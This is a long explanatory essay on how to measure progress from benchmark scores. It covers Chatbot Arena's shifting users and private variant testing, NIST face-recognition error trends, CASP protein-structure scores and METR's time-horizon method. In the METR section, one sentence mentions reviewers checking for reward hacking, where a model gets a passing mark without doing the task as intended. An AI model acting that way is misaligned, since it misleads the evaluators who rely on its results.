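*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that Arena's users changed, based on 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024. It included only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17%. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, which suggests that individual users became harder to please.

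The comparisons were much steadier. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The ratings depend on which model wins, so they were far less exposed to this drift than a score for each answer would have been.

User satisfaction would have been a poor measure of progress on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 Elo points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, because users' expectations rose roughly as much as the models improved.

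Researchers can use unchanged models to correct even absolute judgements. When Chen and colleagues used other fixed models to estimate each month's shift and subtracted it, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The WMT study avoided the problem by having people rate old and new translations at the same time. Organisers who collect ratings year by year need anchors for them as much as for comparisons.

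Anchors don't protect Arena's ratings from every change. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. The questions in these chats are longer and harder on average, and no vote is a tie. Arena found two new biases in the votes and corrected for them, but harder questions can also widen the gaps between models. When Arena introduced a category of expert questions in 2025, it reported that they separated models more sharply. If the same happens with the new votes, a developer's next model could gain more points than its last one did for the same improvement.

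### Private tests, unequal sampling and missing anchors

In April 2025, researchers at Cohere and at several universities and institutes published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a detailed criticism of Arena. It drew on about two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Cohere develops models itself, and the researchers disclosed that several of them had submitted its models to Arena and that they began the study after noticing that one of these appeared less often than rival models.

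Developers could test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and Arena published a score only for a model that became public. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to Arena also differed from the one it released publicly. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's organisers, who called the submitted version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

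Arena also showed some models much more often than others. The most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while those from Reka, a small developer, never appeared in more than 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Showing a model less often makes its rating less precise but does not necessarily make it too low, because the calculation can give more weight to rarely shown pairs. The extra data developers get when their models are shown more often may matter more, since they can use people's questions to train their next models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on questions from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%,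 but it improved little on other tasks. A developer with more data could therefore improve faster on Arena than elsewhere.

The removal of old models is the bigger problem for measuring a trend over several years. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without notifying their developers, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries. A removed model's past votes still count, but it gets no votes against newer models. Arena's rules allow it to retire a model when the developer has a newer one in the same series. That makes sense for visitors, who want good answers, but prevents a direct comparison between a developer's old and new models.

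The organisers of LMArena, as the site was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any developer could submit private models if there was capacity, and that their testing policy had been public since March 2024. They also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain on Arena. This is a fair objection to the exact figure, though the questions resemble those on the site.

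One of the disagreements is mostly about definitions. LMArena rejected a figure of about 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The 9% figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. If open-weight models are included, Singh and colleagues' estimate is 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

### Why the best of many variants looks like faster progress

If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, their measured ratings will still differ by chance because each is based on a limited number of votes. If the developer then publishes the highest rating, that variant will look better than the others only because of chance.

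Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the site. They submitted the same model twice under different labels, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the difference was noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer who can pick the higher rating still benefits from the noise. Two different variants of another Cohere model scored 38 points apart.

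If the chance errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected bonus from choosing the best of N equally good variants is

bonus = c(N) × σ,

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one variant, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a σ of about 10, so the best of ten would have a bonus of 15 points on average, and the best of 27 a bonus of 20.

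A constant bonus raises a developer's ratings but not its rate of improvement, since it appears in both scores and drops out of the difference. The rate is wrong only when the number of variants changes. This invented developer's models really improve by 50 points every year:

| Year | True rating | Variants tested | Expected bonus | Published rating | Apparent rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
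| 1 | 1,200 | 1 | 0 | 1,200 | – |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1 | 0 | 1,250 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 10 | 15 | 1,315 | 65 |
| 4 | 1,350 | 27 | 20 | 1,370 | 55 |

In year 3 the developer seems to accelerate, from 50 points a year to 65, although only its testing has changed. In year 4 it seems to slow down, because going from ten variants to 27 adds less than going from one to ten. If it kept testing 27 variants, its apparent rate would return to 50. The error is larger when releases are closer together. If the developer had gone from one variant to ten between releases six months apart, the extra 15 points would have added 30 points to the yearly rate.

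The size of the effect depends on the spread between variants. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but the April 2025 version of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread in the simulation. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That fits the formula above with a σ of about 5, which is plausible for that many votes.

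Real variants differ in quality, so part of the bonus reflects a real difference. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and the chance errors one of 10, the total spread is √(20² + 10²), or about 22. The best-scoring of ten variants would then have a bonus of about 34 points, with 27 due to a better model and 7 due to luck. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, and this does benefit the model's users. But those 27 points come from choosing between variants, so a rival that made equally good variants but could test only one on Arena would appear to be improving more slowly.

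The part of a rating that is due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. If a model has 1,000 votes from private testing and gets 2,000 more after its release, a lucky bonus of 15 points falls to about 5. If only the new votes count, the bonus disappears. LMArena is therefore right that the bias doesn't last, provided the model stays on the site and people wait for the new votes, but many will already have read the rating published on the day of release.

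Private testing also lets developers hide failures. A developer can drop a planned model that scores below its predecessor, so its published scores may rise steadily even if half of its attempts scored lower than the model before. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, without letting developers withdraw any, and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

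Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants before a release and receive the results privately. Other rules have become stricter. Since September 2025, Arena has marked privately tested models "preliminary" until they have enough new votes, though the policy doesn't specify how many. Developers who want a leaderboard score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Public models now typically have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena can adjust this.

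Anyone calculating a developer's rate of improvement from Arena can now wait until the "preliminary" mark is removed. Waiting removes most of the luck, but not the advantage of having chosen among many variants. To correct for that advantage, they would need to know how many variants the developer tested before each release, and Arena's policy doesn't require anyone to publish that number.

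## Face recognition: each developer's record on a secret test set

NIST, which runs TREC, also tests face recognition software. Its tables list a developer's successive submissions with their dates, so anyone can calculate how fast that developer's errors fell. On Arena, outsiders see only part of each developer's record, because developers can try several versions of a model in private.

NIST long called these tests the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In 2023 it split them into two series, and the recognition tests became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. Developers take part for free by sending NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers against photographs the developers never see. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025)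 describes the tests as repeatable and the datasets as "sequestered". Because the photographs stay at NIST, it can reuse an old test on new software with much less risk that the software has already learned the answers.

Face recognition has two main tasks. In verification, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. In identification, it searches a database for the person in a photograph.

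### Misses and false alarms

An identification program compares a photograph with everyone in the database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns the people who score at or above a threshold. It can go wrong in two ways:

- The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway.

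Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more misses. In NIST's 2018 test, a program from the Chinese company Yitu missed 2.0% of people when the threshold allowed a false positive in one search in a thousand. It missed 1.1% at one in a hundred and 0.6% at one in ten. If NIST had measured the same program at the strictest setting one year and the loosest the next, its misses would have appeared to fall by more than two thirds. NIST therefore adjusts each program's threshold to produce the same false positive rate before comparing misses.

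For police investigations, where a person checks the results, NIST sets no threshold. The program always returns a list of candidates, so the false positive rate is fixed here too. The rank-one miss rate is the share of searches in which the right person isn't at the top of the list.

The database also has to stay the same size, because a larger one contains more lookalikes. Microsoft's best program of 2018 had a rank-one miss rate of 0.27% among 640,000 people and 0.45% among 12 million.

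### From 4.1% to 0.23%

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested 127 programs from 39 companies and one university. The main collection held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, mostly police mugshots. To measure progress, NIST also rebuilt the smaller collection from its 2014 report and repeated that report's test exactly, with searches among 1.6 million people.

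ASIS's *Good with Faces* (2019) gives rounded failure rates of 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. More precisely, the rank-one miss rate was 4.1% for the best program of October 2013, from Japan's NEC, and 0.23% for the best of June 2018, from Microsoft. NEC's program had failed in 2,043 of 50,000 searches, and 1,929 of those succeeded in 2018. With false positives held to one in a thousand, the miss rate fell proportionally less, from 9.7% to 1.6%.

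At least 28 developers now had a lower rank-one miss rate than the best program of 2013, and about 19 beat it when NIST applied a threshold. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to convolutional neural networks, a type of network suited to images, which had replaced or supplemented older methods. NIST can't confirm this from the test, because it doesn't see how the programs work, but gains by so many developers are consistent with many of them adopting the same method.

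The change of pace is easier to judge from ratios than from percentage points. A fall from 4% to 2% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.2% both halve the number of failed searches, although the former is worth 2 points and the latter only 0.2. A convenient measure is the halving time, which is how long the error takes to fall by half at a steady rate:

halving time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(old error / new error).

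In the 56 months from October 2013 to June 2018, the best miss rate fell by a factor of 17.8, which gives a halving time of 56 × 0.693 / 2.88, or about 13 months. Between February 2010 and October 2013, NEC, the leader, reduced its misses by a factor of only 1.4, which gives a halving time of seven and a half years. ASIS's rounded figures of 5% and 4% would give more than eleven years.

The acceleration looks much weaker in percentage points. The rounded error fell by about 0.3 points a year in the earlier period, and the more exact error fell by 0.8 points a year in the later one, so the rate only tripled. A slowdown in points is also almost certain eventually, because an error of 0.23% can't fall by another 0.8 points.

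Halving times are closely related to log-odds. When the error e is small, the log-odds of success are approximately −ln e, so each halving of the error adds about 0.69 to the log-odds.

### Three developers in four months

The 2018 test had two phases, in February and June, and NIST gave developers technical feedback after each. The table compares three developers' best programs from each phase by their rank-one miss rates on the new mugshots, in searches among 1.6 million people. Neurotechnology is a Lithuanian company and Idemia a French one.

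| Developer | February | June | Fall in points | Ratio | Halving time | Rank of June program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.25 | 1.8 | 4.9 months | 1 |
| Neurotechnology | 4.7% | 0.82% | 3.9 | 5.7 | 1.7 months | 16 |
| Idemia | 1.13% | 0.92% | 0.21 | 1.2 | 14 months | 21 |

Neurotechnology improved fastest by a wide margin but ranked 16th, while Microsoft ranked first and improved much more slowly. Microsoft and Idemia seem to have improved by about the same number of points, but Microsoft removed nearly half of its remaining misses and Idemia removed less than a fifth.

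Chance explains very little of this. NIST ran 154,549 searches for people who were in the database, so Microsoft's 0.31% miss rate has a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. But a halving time calculated from two submissions four months apart is a poor forecast of later progress. If Neurotechnology kept improving at its measured rate, its misses would fall more than a hundredfold in a year. The company probably made a large one-time change, perhaps one its rivals had made earlier.

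Errors in the test set also distort the comparison. Grother and colleagues inspected 600 searches in which one or both of the two leading programs had failed to list the right person among the top 50. About 15% of the image pairs showed two different people under one name, and about 30% included a picture of a tattoo of a face. The researchers estimated that such cases, which no program could match correctly, make up 0.18% of all searches, so even a perfect program would have a miss rate of about that much.

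Subtracting this from Microsoft's figures leaves 0.38% in February and 0.13% in June. The February figure is then 2.9 times the June figure instead of 1.8 times, and the halving time drops from 4.9 months to 2.7. Idemia's halving time drops only from 14 months to 11. Bad labels hide more of the leader's progress because they make up a larger part of its remaining errors.

NEC, which has a longer record, cut its rank-one miss rate on the 2014 photographs from 4.1% in October 2013 to 1.4% in June 2018, a halving time of three years. The 13-month halving time calculated above is for the frontier, which passed from NEC to Microsoft, not for either company. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) notes that NEC's June 2018 program made twenty times as many misses as a later one, NEC-2, but was much faster. A developer may submit a program built for speed, so a change between two submissions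 can reflect a different aim as well as progress.

### Slower gains since 2018

NIST has kept the series open, and from autumn 2019 it updated the identification results continuously instead of waiting for a large report. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) also describes a new requirement that developers reach high accuracy in verification before they can enter. Excluding weak programs raises the average result even if no developer improves, but it doesn't affect the record of a developer who stays in the test.

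The verification results give the clearest evidence of the recent pace. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compares the ten best programs less than three years old with the ten best older ones. Brendan Klare works for ROC, one of the developers tested, but he used NIST's public tables. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed. When programs compared visa photographs with pictures taken at border crossings, the older ones made about 1.5 times as many errors as the newer ones. A 1.5-fold reduction in three years means that errors halve about every five years.

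The flat mugshot score could mean either that developers had stopped improving at this task or that most of the remaining errors were bad labels. NIST could find out which by inspecting the failures again, removing the impossible pairs and recalculating the old and new results. The visa and border photographs were still hard enough to separate newer programs from older ones, and progress on them was slow compared with 2018, when most developers roughly halved their errors in four months. That suggests a real slowdown, although the 2018 figures come from identification and the visa and border figures from verification.

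Some developers may still be improving quickly. In an August 2026 press release, *IDEMIA Public Security reinforces leadership in trusted biometrics by achieving top results*, Idemia claimed over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 submission. If the two submissions were a year apart, errors would be halving about every 16 months. This is one company's account of its own results, and the company chose which comparison to publish.

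Trade news often reports progress as a change of rank, which is less useful than the ratio of the old and new programs' miss rates. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*, the latest program from Entrust-owned Onfido placed 178th for visa and border photographs in January 2026, up from 289th for its predecessor. More than 350 programs had entered the verification test by then. Readers can calculate the ratio themselves because NIST reports each program's miss rate at a fixed false match rate of one in a million.

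### Ageing, leaks and other kinds of photograph

A secret test set becomes outdated like any other. The photographs in the 2014 collection date from 2000 to 2009, and NIST selected them with a face detector of that period. The detector dropped pictures in which it couldn't find a face, so the test left out many poorly lit ones. The 2018 collection has photographs up to 2017 and a looser filter. At most thresholds, programs missed roughly twice as many people in the 2018 collection as in the 2014 one.

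NIST could measure this difference because it ran the 2018 programs on both collections. It has since stopped using some other datasets, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). To continue the trend, NIST needs to run some of the same programs on each replacement and the dataset it replaces.

A test set also becomes less secret with repeated use. Developers learn a little about the hidden photographs from every published result, and a developer who submits many versions can keep whatever scores better. NIST limits this in the verification test by accepting a new submission from each developer only once every four months.

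Luck alone would barely help a developer, because the test is so large. With a standard error of 0.014 points, the luckiest of ten equally good versions would score about 0.02 points better than its true rate, or 0.29% instead of 0.31%. Learning what kind of photograph the set contains could help much more. Grother and colleagues expected that developers who had taken part in only one phase might improve once they knew their initial results. Some of that improvement would be real, for example if a developer fixed a fault that the test revealed, but some might apply only to NIST's photographs.

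Even a real gain on one set of photographs may be smaller on another. Neurotechnology's rank-one miss rate on the older collection halved, from 2.8% in February to 1.4% in June, while on the new mugshots it fell nearly sixfold. The ranking of two programs can also depend on the time between photographs. When the photographs were about two years apart, a program from the Chinese company Megvii missed 0.94% of people and one from ISystems missed 1.01%. After 18 years, Megvii's program missed 11.1% and ISystems' missed 4.0%.

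The most extreme case is the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology. With false positives held to one in a thousand, its miss rate on the new mugshots fell from 9.1% in February to 2.0% in June, halving about every two months. The June result was the best of all. On pictures from cheap webcams, its miss rate rose from 10.7% to 36.5% over the same period, and the June program ranked 53rd. Loosening the threshold a hundredfold only lowered the June webcam miss rate to 33.7%. The program may have failed to process about a third of the webcam pictures, which NIST counts as misses.

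## Protein structure prediction: how a breakthrough showed in the scores

NIST can reuse its photographs because it keeps them secret, but the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, need new test items for every round because biologists publish the answers soon afterwards. The assessors therefore have to measure progress by comparing scores on different items. In 2020 those scores rose so much that the organisers declared a fifty-year-old problem largely solved.

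A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to read, but finding the shape takes a laboratory experiment that can last months or years. Every two years since 1994, CASP has tested how well computers can predict the shape from the sequence. Biologists give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished, so the programs cannot have learned the answers in training. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit up to five predictions, while fully automatic programs have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97 research groups tested 215 methods in 2020.

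The main score is GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test Total Score. The assessors' software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its correct position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines GDT_TS as the average of four percentages, which are the shares of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. If the four shares are 60%, 80%, 92% and 100%, then

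GDT_TS = (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83.

When a prediction scores above 50, its overall fold is usually right. Even a perfect method is very unlikely to score 100, because the experimental structures contain errors. Results from earlier rounds had suggested a ceiling of about 90.

### What a z-score leaves out

To rank the groups, CASP converts their scores on each target into z-scores:

z = (group's score − average score) / standard deviation of all scores.

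It then removes predictions more than two standard deviations below the average and recalculates the z-scores without them, so that a few very bad predictions don't distort the scale. Any z-score below −2 counts as −2. A group's total is the sum of its z-scores over all targets.

Both the average and the standard deviation come from the current round, so a z-score contains no information about earlier rounds. In this invented example, a field starts from the same position and then develops in three different ways:

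| | Average GDT_TS | Standard deviation | Best GDT_TS | Best z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 40 | 8 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Round 2, nobody improves | 40 | 8 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Round 2, everybody gains 25 points | 65 | 8 | 85 | 2.5 |
| Round 2, the leader gains 22 and the average 30 | 70 | 8 | 82 | 1.5 |

The leader's z-score is the same whether the field stagnates or advances from roughly correct folds to detailed structures. In the last row, the z-score falls even though the leader improved by 22 points.

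In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won by a wide margin. CASP's *TS Analysis* gives it a summed z-score of 244.0 over 92 domains, an average of 2.65 per domain. Domains are whole proteins or parts of proteins that the assessors score separately. The runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, had 90.8, an average of 0.99. AlphaFold 2's total is the same when CASP replaces negative z-scores with zero, so it was not below average on any domain.

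These figures show an unusually large lead. They don't establish that AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate as its closest rival, or that it was better than the 2018 winner. If every group had entered AlphaFold 2, their average z-score would have been zero.

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4, with 58 of the 92 domains above 90. These scores would have been just as high whatever other groups submitted, because GDT_TS depends only on the prediction and the experimental structure. It can therefore reveal a breakthrough when earlier rounds provide scores on targets of similar difficulty.

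The z-scores also don't show how much the other groups improved. *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14* (Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, 2020) found a significant improvement in the best predictions even with AlphaFold 2 left out. Servers in 2020 did about as well as the best groups of any kind had done in 2018, when the first version of AlphaFold led the field.

### Comparing targets of different difficulty

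A change in the mix of targets can raise or lower the average score by itself. Suppose the best predictions always score 90 on easy targets and 40 on hard ones. If 75% of the targets are easy in one round and 40% are easy in the next, the average drops from 77.5 to 60, even though no program has become worse.

A target is easier to predict when biologists already know the structure of a related protein, because a program can copy and adjust that structure, called a template. In *CASP14 data and statistics*, Kryshtafovych (2020) compares rounds by how much of the targets the templates cover and how similar the templates' sequences are to the targets'. He concludes that the 2020 targets were harder than those of previous rounds, so an easier test can't explain the rise in scores.

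CASP sorts targets into four classes, ranging from those with an obvious template to "free modelling" targets, which have no detectable relative among the known structures. The assessors also rate each target's difficulty on a continuous scale, based on how closely its sequence and structure resemble known ones. They plot the best GDT_TS for every target against its difficulty and draw a trend line for each round. Comparing two rounds' trend lines at the same difficulty is fair even if one round had more hard targets.

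The continuous scale measures progress better than the classes do, because the organisers assign a target's class partly by how well servers did on it. As servers improve, some targets that would once have counted as hard may be put in an easier class. The targets left in the hard class are then harder on average, so scores in that class rise too little to reflect the improvement.

*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes progress in the 2006 round differently, by comparing predictions with the best single template. If copying the template would give a score of 60 and the prediction scores 66, the program has added 6 points. The comparison works only for targets that have a template, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

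None of these methods corrects for errors in the experimental structures. In 2020 the trend line fell from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest, but the hardest targets also tended to have the poorest experimental data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of poor data. Researchers later reanalysed the laboratory data for one of the three lowest-scoring targets, and the new structure matched AlphaFold 2's prediction with a GDT_TS of 89. Such errors make the best program look worse than it is, as the wrongly labelled photographs did in NIST's test.

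### Extending the earlier trend

According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the best median score across all targets rose from 47 in 1994 to around 60 in 2002, then stagnated. On the hardest targets, the best scores were much lower, and programs didn't get the fold right for most proteins until 2018.

The table adds a second measure, the accuracy of contact predictions. A contact is a pair of amino acids that touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart in the chain. Programs infer contacts by comparing related sequences, because positions that touch often mutate together.

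| Round | Best median GDT_TS, all targets | Best GDT_TS on the hardest targets (trend line) | Accuracy of best contact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | – | – |
| 2002 | about 60 | – | about 20% |
| 2014 | about 60 | – | about 20% |
| 2016 | – | – | just under 50% |
| 2018 | – | above 60 | about 70% |
| 2020 | 92.4 | about 85 | about 70% |

A simple test for a breakthrough is to extend the earlier trend and compare the new result with it. If the best median had stayed flat after 2002, it would have been 60 in 2020. If it had followed a straight line from 47 in 1994 to 60 in 2016, rising 0.59 points a year, it would have reached 62 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4, at least 30 points above either forecast.

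Chance can't explain a gap of that size. Even if scores vary between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 92 domains has a standard error of only about 2. Manual corrections don't explain it either. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the category that allows human help, but Jumper and colleagues found that their interventions added 1.14 points to its average score. By the end of the round, they had improved the automatic system so much that the interventions were worth only 0.01 points.

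How large AlphaFold 2's jump looks depends heavily on the baseline. Between 1994 and 2002, the best median rose by about 1.6 points a year. Extending that line to 2020 gives 89, only 3 points below AlphaFold 2's score. That line is the wrong baseline, because by 2016 it was already more than 20 points too high. Still, the average pace over the whole 26 years was not much faster than in the first eight. The breakthrough was that most of the progress after 2002 came within a few years, following a long period without any.

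It is harder to say whether 2020 was a second breakthrough or a continuation of the one in 2018. On the hardest targets, the best score rose from about 60 in 2018 to 85 in 2020. If the 2016 score was 50, a line through 2016 and 2018 predicts 70 for 2020, well below the actual score. If the 2016 score was 40, the line predicts 80, only 5 points below. 2020 looks more exceptional when we compare the remaining errors. The distance to a perfect score fell from about 40 points in 2018 to 15 in 2020, a factor of 2.7. Even if the 2016 score was only 40, that distance fell by a factor of only 1.5 from 2016 to 2018. Three rounds are too few for the statistical tests for a change in slope that researchers have applied to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

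Contact predictions gave an early sign of the change. Better statistical methods raised their accuracy to just under 50% in 2016, but that was still too low to improve the predicted structures much. In 2018 neural networks raised it to about 70%, and the structures improved sharply. In 2020 contact accuracy didn't rise, probably because researchers had moved on to predicting exact distances. Anyone who followed only this measure would have missed the biggest gain in the structures, which came that year.

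### Data, computing power and the word "solved"

Biologists had been adding sequences and structures to public databases throughout these years, so better data might have raised the scores without better methods. The long stagnation is good evidence that data was not the whole explanation, because contact accuracy stayed at about 20% from 2000 to 2014 while the sequence databases grew enormously. In 2018 the best predictions for free-modelling targets were still worse when a protein had few known relatives. In 2020 Kryshtafovych and colleagues no longer found this pattern, although DeepMind, using a much larger set of proteins, found that accuracy tended to drop when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

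The new methods still needed a lot of training data. Neural networks have been much less successful with RNA, another type of chain molecule, and the organisers think this is mainly because far fewer RNA structures are known. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more data, researchers could train AlphaFold 2 on the databases of 2010 and run the best program of 2010 with those of 2020, much as the SMART team ran its search methods on tests from different years.

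Some people also suspected that DeepMind had won through computing power that university groups couldn't afford. The organisers considered this unclear. They thought the other participants together probably had far more computing power and staff than DeepMind, but divided among many competing groups. Baker's group reported similar accuracy with its own neural network within a year, so the method didn't depend on resources that only DeepMind had. For measuring progress, the objection matters only if the goal is to measure how much accuracy a given amount of computing power produces. CASP scores can't be used for that, because CASP limits the time for each prediction but not the computing power.

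The organisers' claim that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem, at least for single proteins with a stable shape, drew two further objections. One was that a real protein folds without information about its relatives, whereas AlphaFold 2 uses their sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that it often did well even with a single sequence. The other was that a solution should explain how a protein folds, not only predict its final shape. A paper from 1968 had argued that a protein has too many possible shapes to find the right one without a specific path. The organisers called this argument fallacious, because a protein's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape. They added that scientists had designed many working proteins without planning any path. But predicting where a process ends is different from understanding it, and the organisers acknowledged some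 unease about not knowing what the network does. Both objections concern whether to call the problem solved, and neither affects the size of the jump in GDT_TS.

### Once single proteins were near the ceiling

Predictions of single proteins soon stopped being a useful measure of progress. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. They attribute this to the limits of the experiments, since most predictions already match the experimental structures as closely as those limits allow.

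The share of single proteins with poor scores kept falling, although the median barely moved. In 2024 the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 proteins or parts of proteins, and 18 of those 21 came from targets with at least 500 amino acids. When most scores are at the ceiling, the lowest quarter of scores can therefore show more about the rate of improvement than the median.

By then most successful groups were using AlphaFold in some form, so it no longer gave anyone a large lead. In 2024, a public server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median score as the AlphaFold 3 server, but scored more than 10 points lower on seven targets. AlphaFold 2's z-scores would have been much lower than in 2020, even though its predictions were no worse.

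CASP also tested other problems in 2024, and progress on them varied. Accuracy on complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, had risen enormously in 2022. It rose a little more in 2024, but the targets may have been slightly easier. RNA predictions showed no apparent improvement over the previous round and were still poor without a template. AlphaFold 3 did much better than a traditional program on the same targets at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, which matters for drug design. The organisers summed up the round by writing that "things seem to have stalled".

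The 2026 round concentrates on what programs still can't do. The categories listed by CASP (2026) include antibodies attached to their targets, RNA and DNA, molecules that take several shapes, and difficult proteins, such as very large ones or those with few known relatives. Groups could submit predictions until September, and the assessors will publish the results on 29 November, the day before a conference starts.

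In its call for targets, CASP told biologists that a protein is probably not a suitable challenge if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. This is a sensible way to encourage new methods, but it makes comparisons over time much harder. Suppose two programs each succeed on 80% of proteins and their failures are unrelated. On a test of only the proteins the first one fails on, the first scores 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally good. In practice the effect is smaller, because the programs' failures overlap and the selection is less strict. But a program could still beat AlphaFold 3 in 2026 without being better on proteins in general, and average scores could fall even if every program had improved.

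Where possible, CASP's assessors will also apply the previous round's criteria, so that a change in scoring isn't mistaken for a change in the programs. For complexes, groups first make predictions without knowing how many copies of each chain there are, which is closer to ordinary research, and then again with this information, which earlier rounds always provided. To keep the targets comparable between rounds too, the organisers could add a small random sample of newly determined structures to each round, whether or not AlphaFold 3 can model them, and run the same versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 on all of them as a fixed reference.

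## METR's time horizon: measuring progress in hours of human work

CASP's assessors use known protein structures to estimate how difficult a protein's structure is to predict. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, estimates how difficult a task is from the time skilled people need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Because the unit is hours of human work, METR can in principle add harder tasks without starting a new scale.

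A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, using 66 new short tasks and two existing task sets, HCAST and RE-Bench. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

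METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR currently measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them. It thinks its lengths probably overstate how long the tasks would take people who already know the project, because its testers start without that background.

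METR then tries different harnesses on a small, separate set of tasks and picks a suitable one for the model. In the main test, it runs the model six times on each task, down from about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing mark without doing the task as intended.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

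probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t))),

where t is the human time for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Each halving of the task's length adds b to the log-odds of success. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.386, so

80% horizon = H / 2^(1.386 / b).

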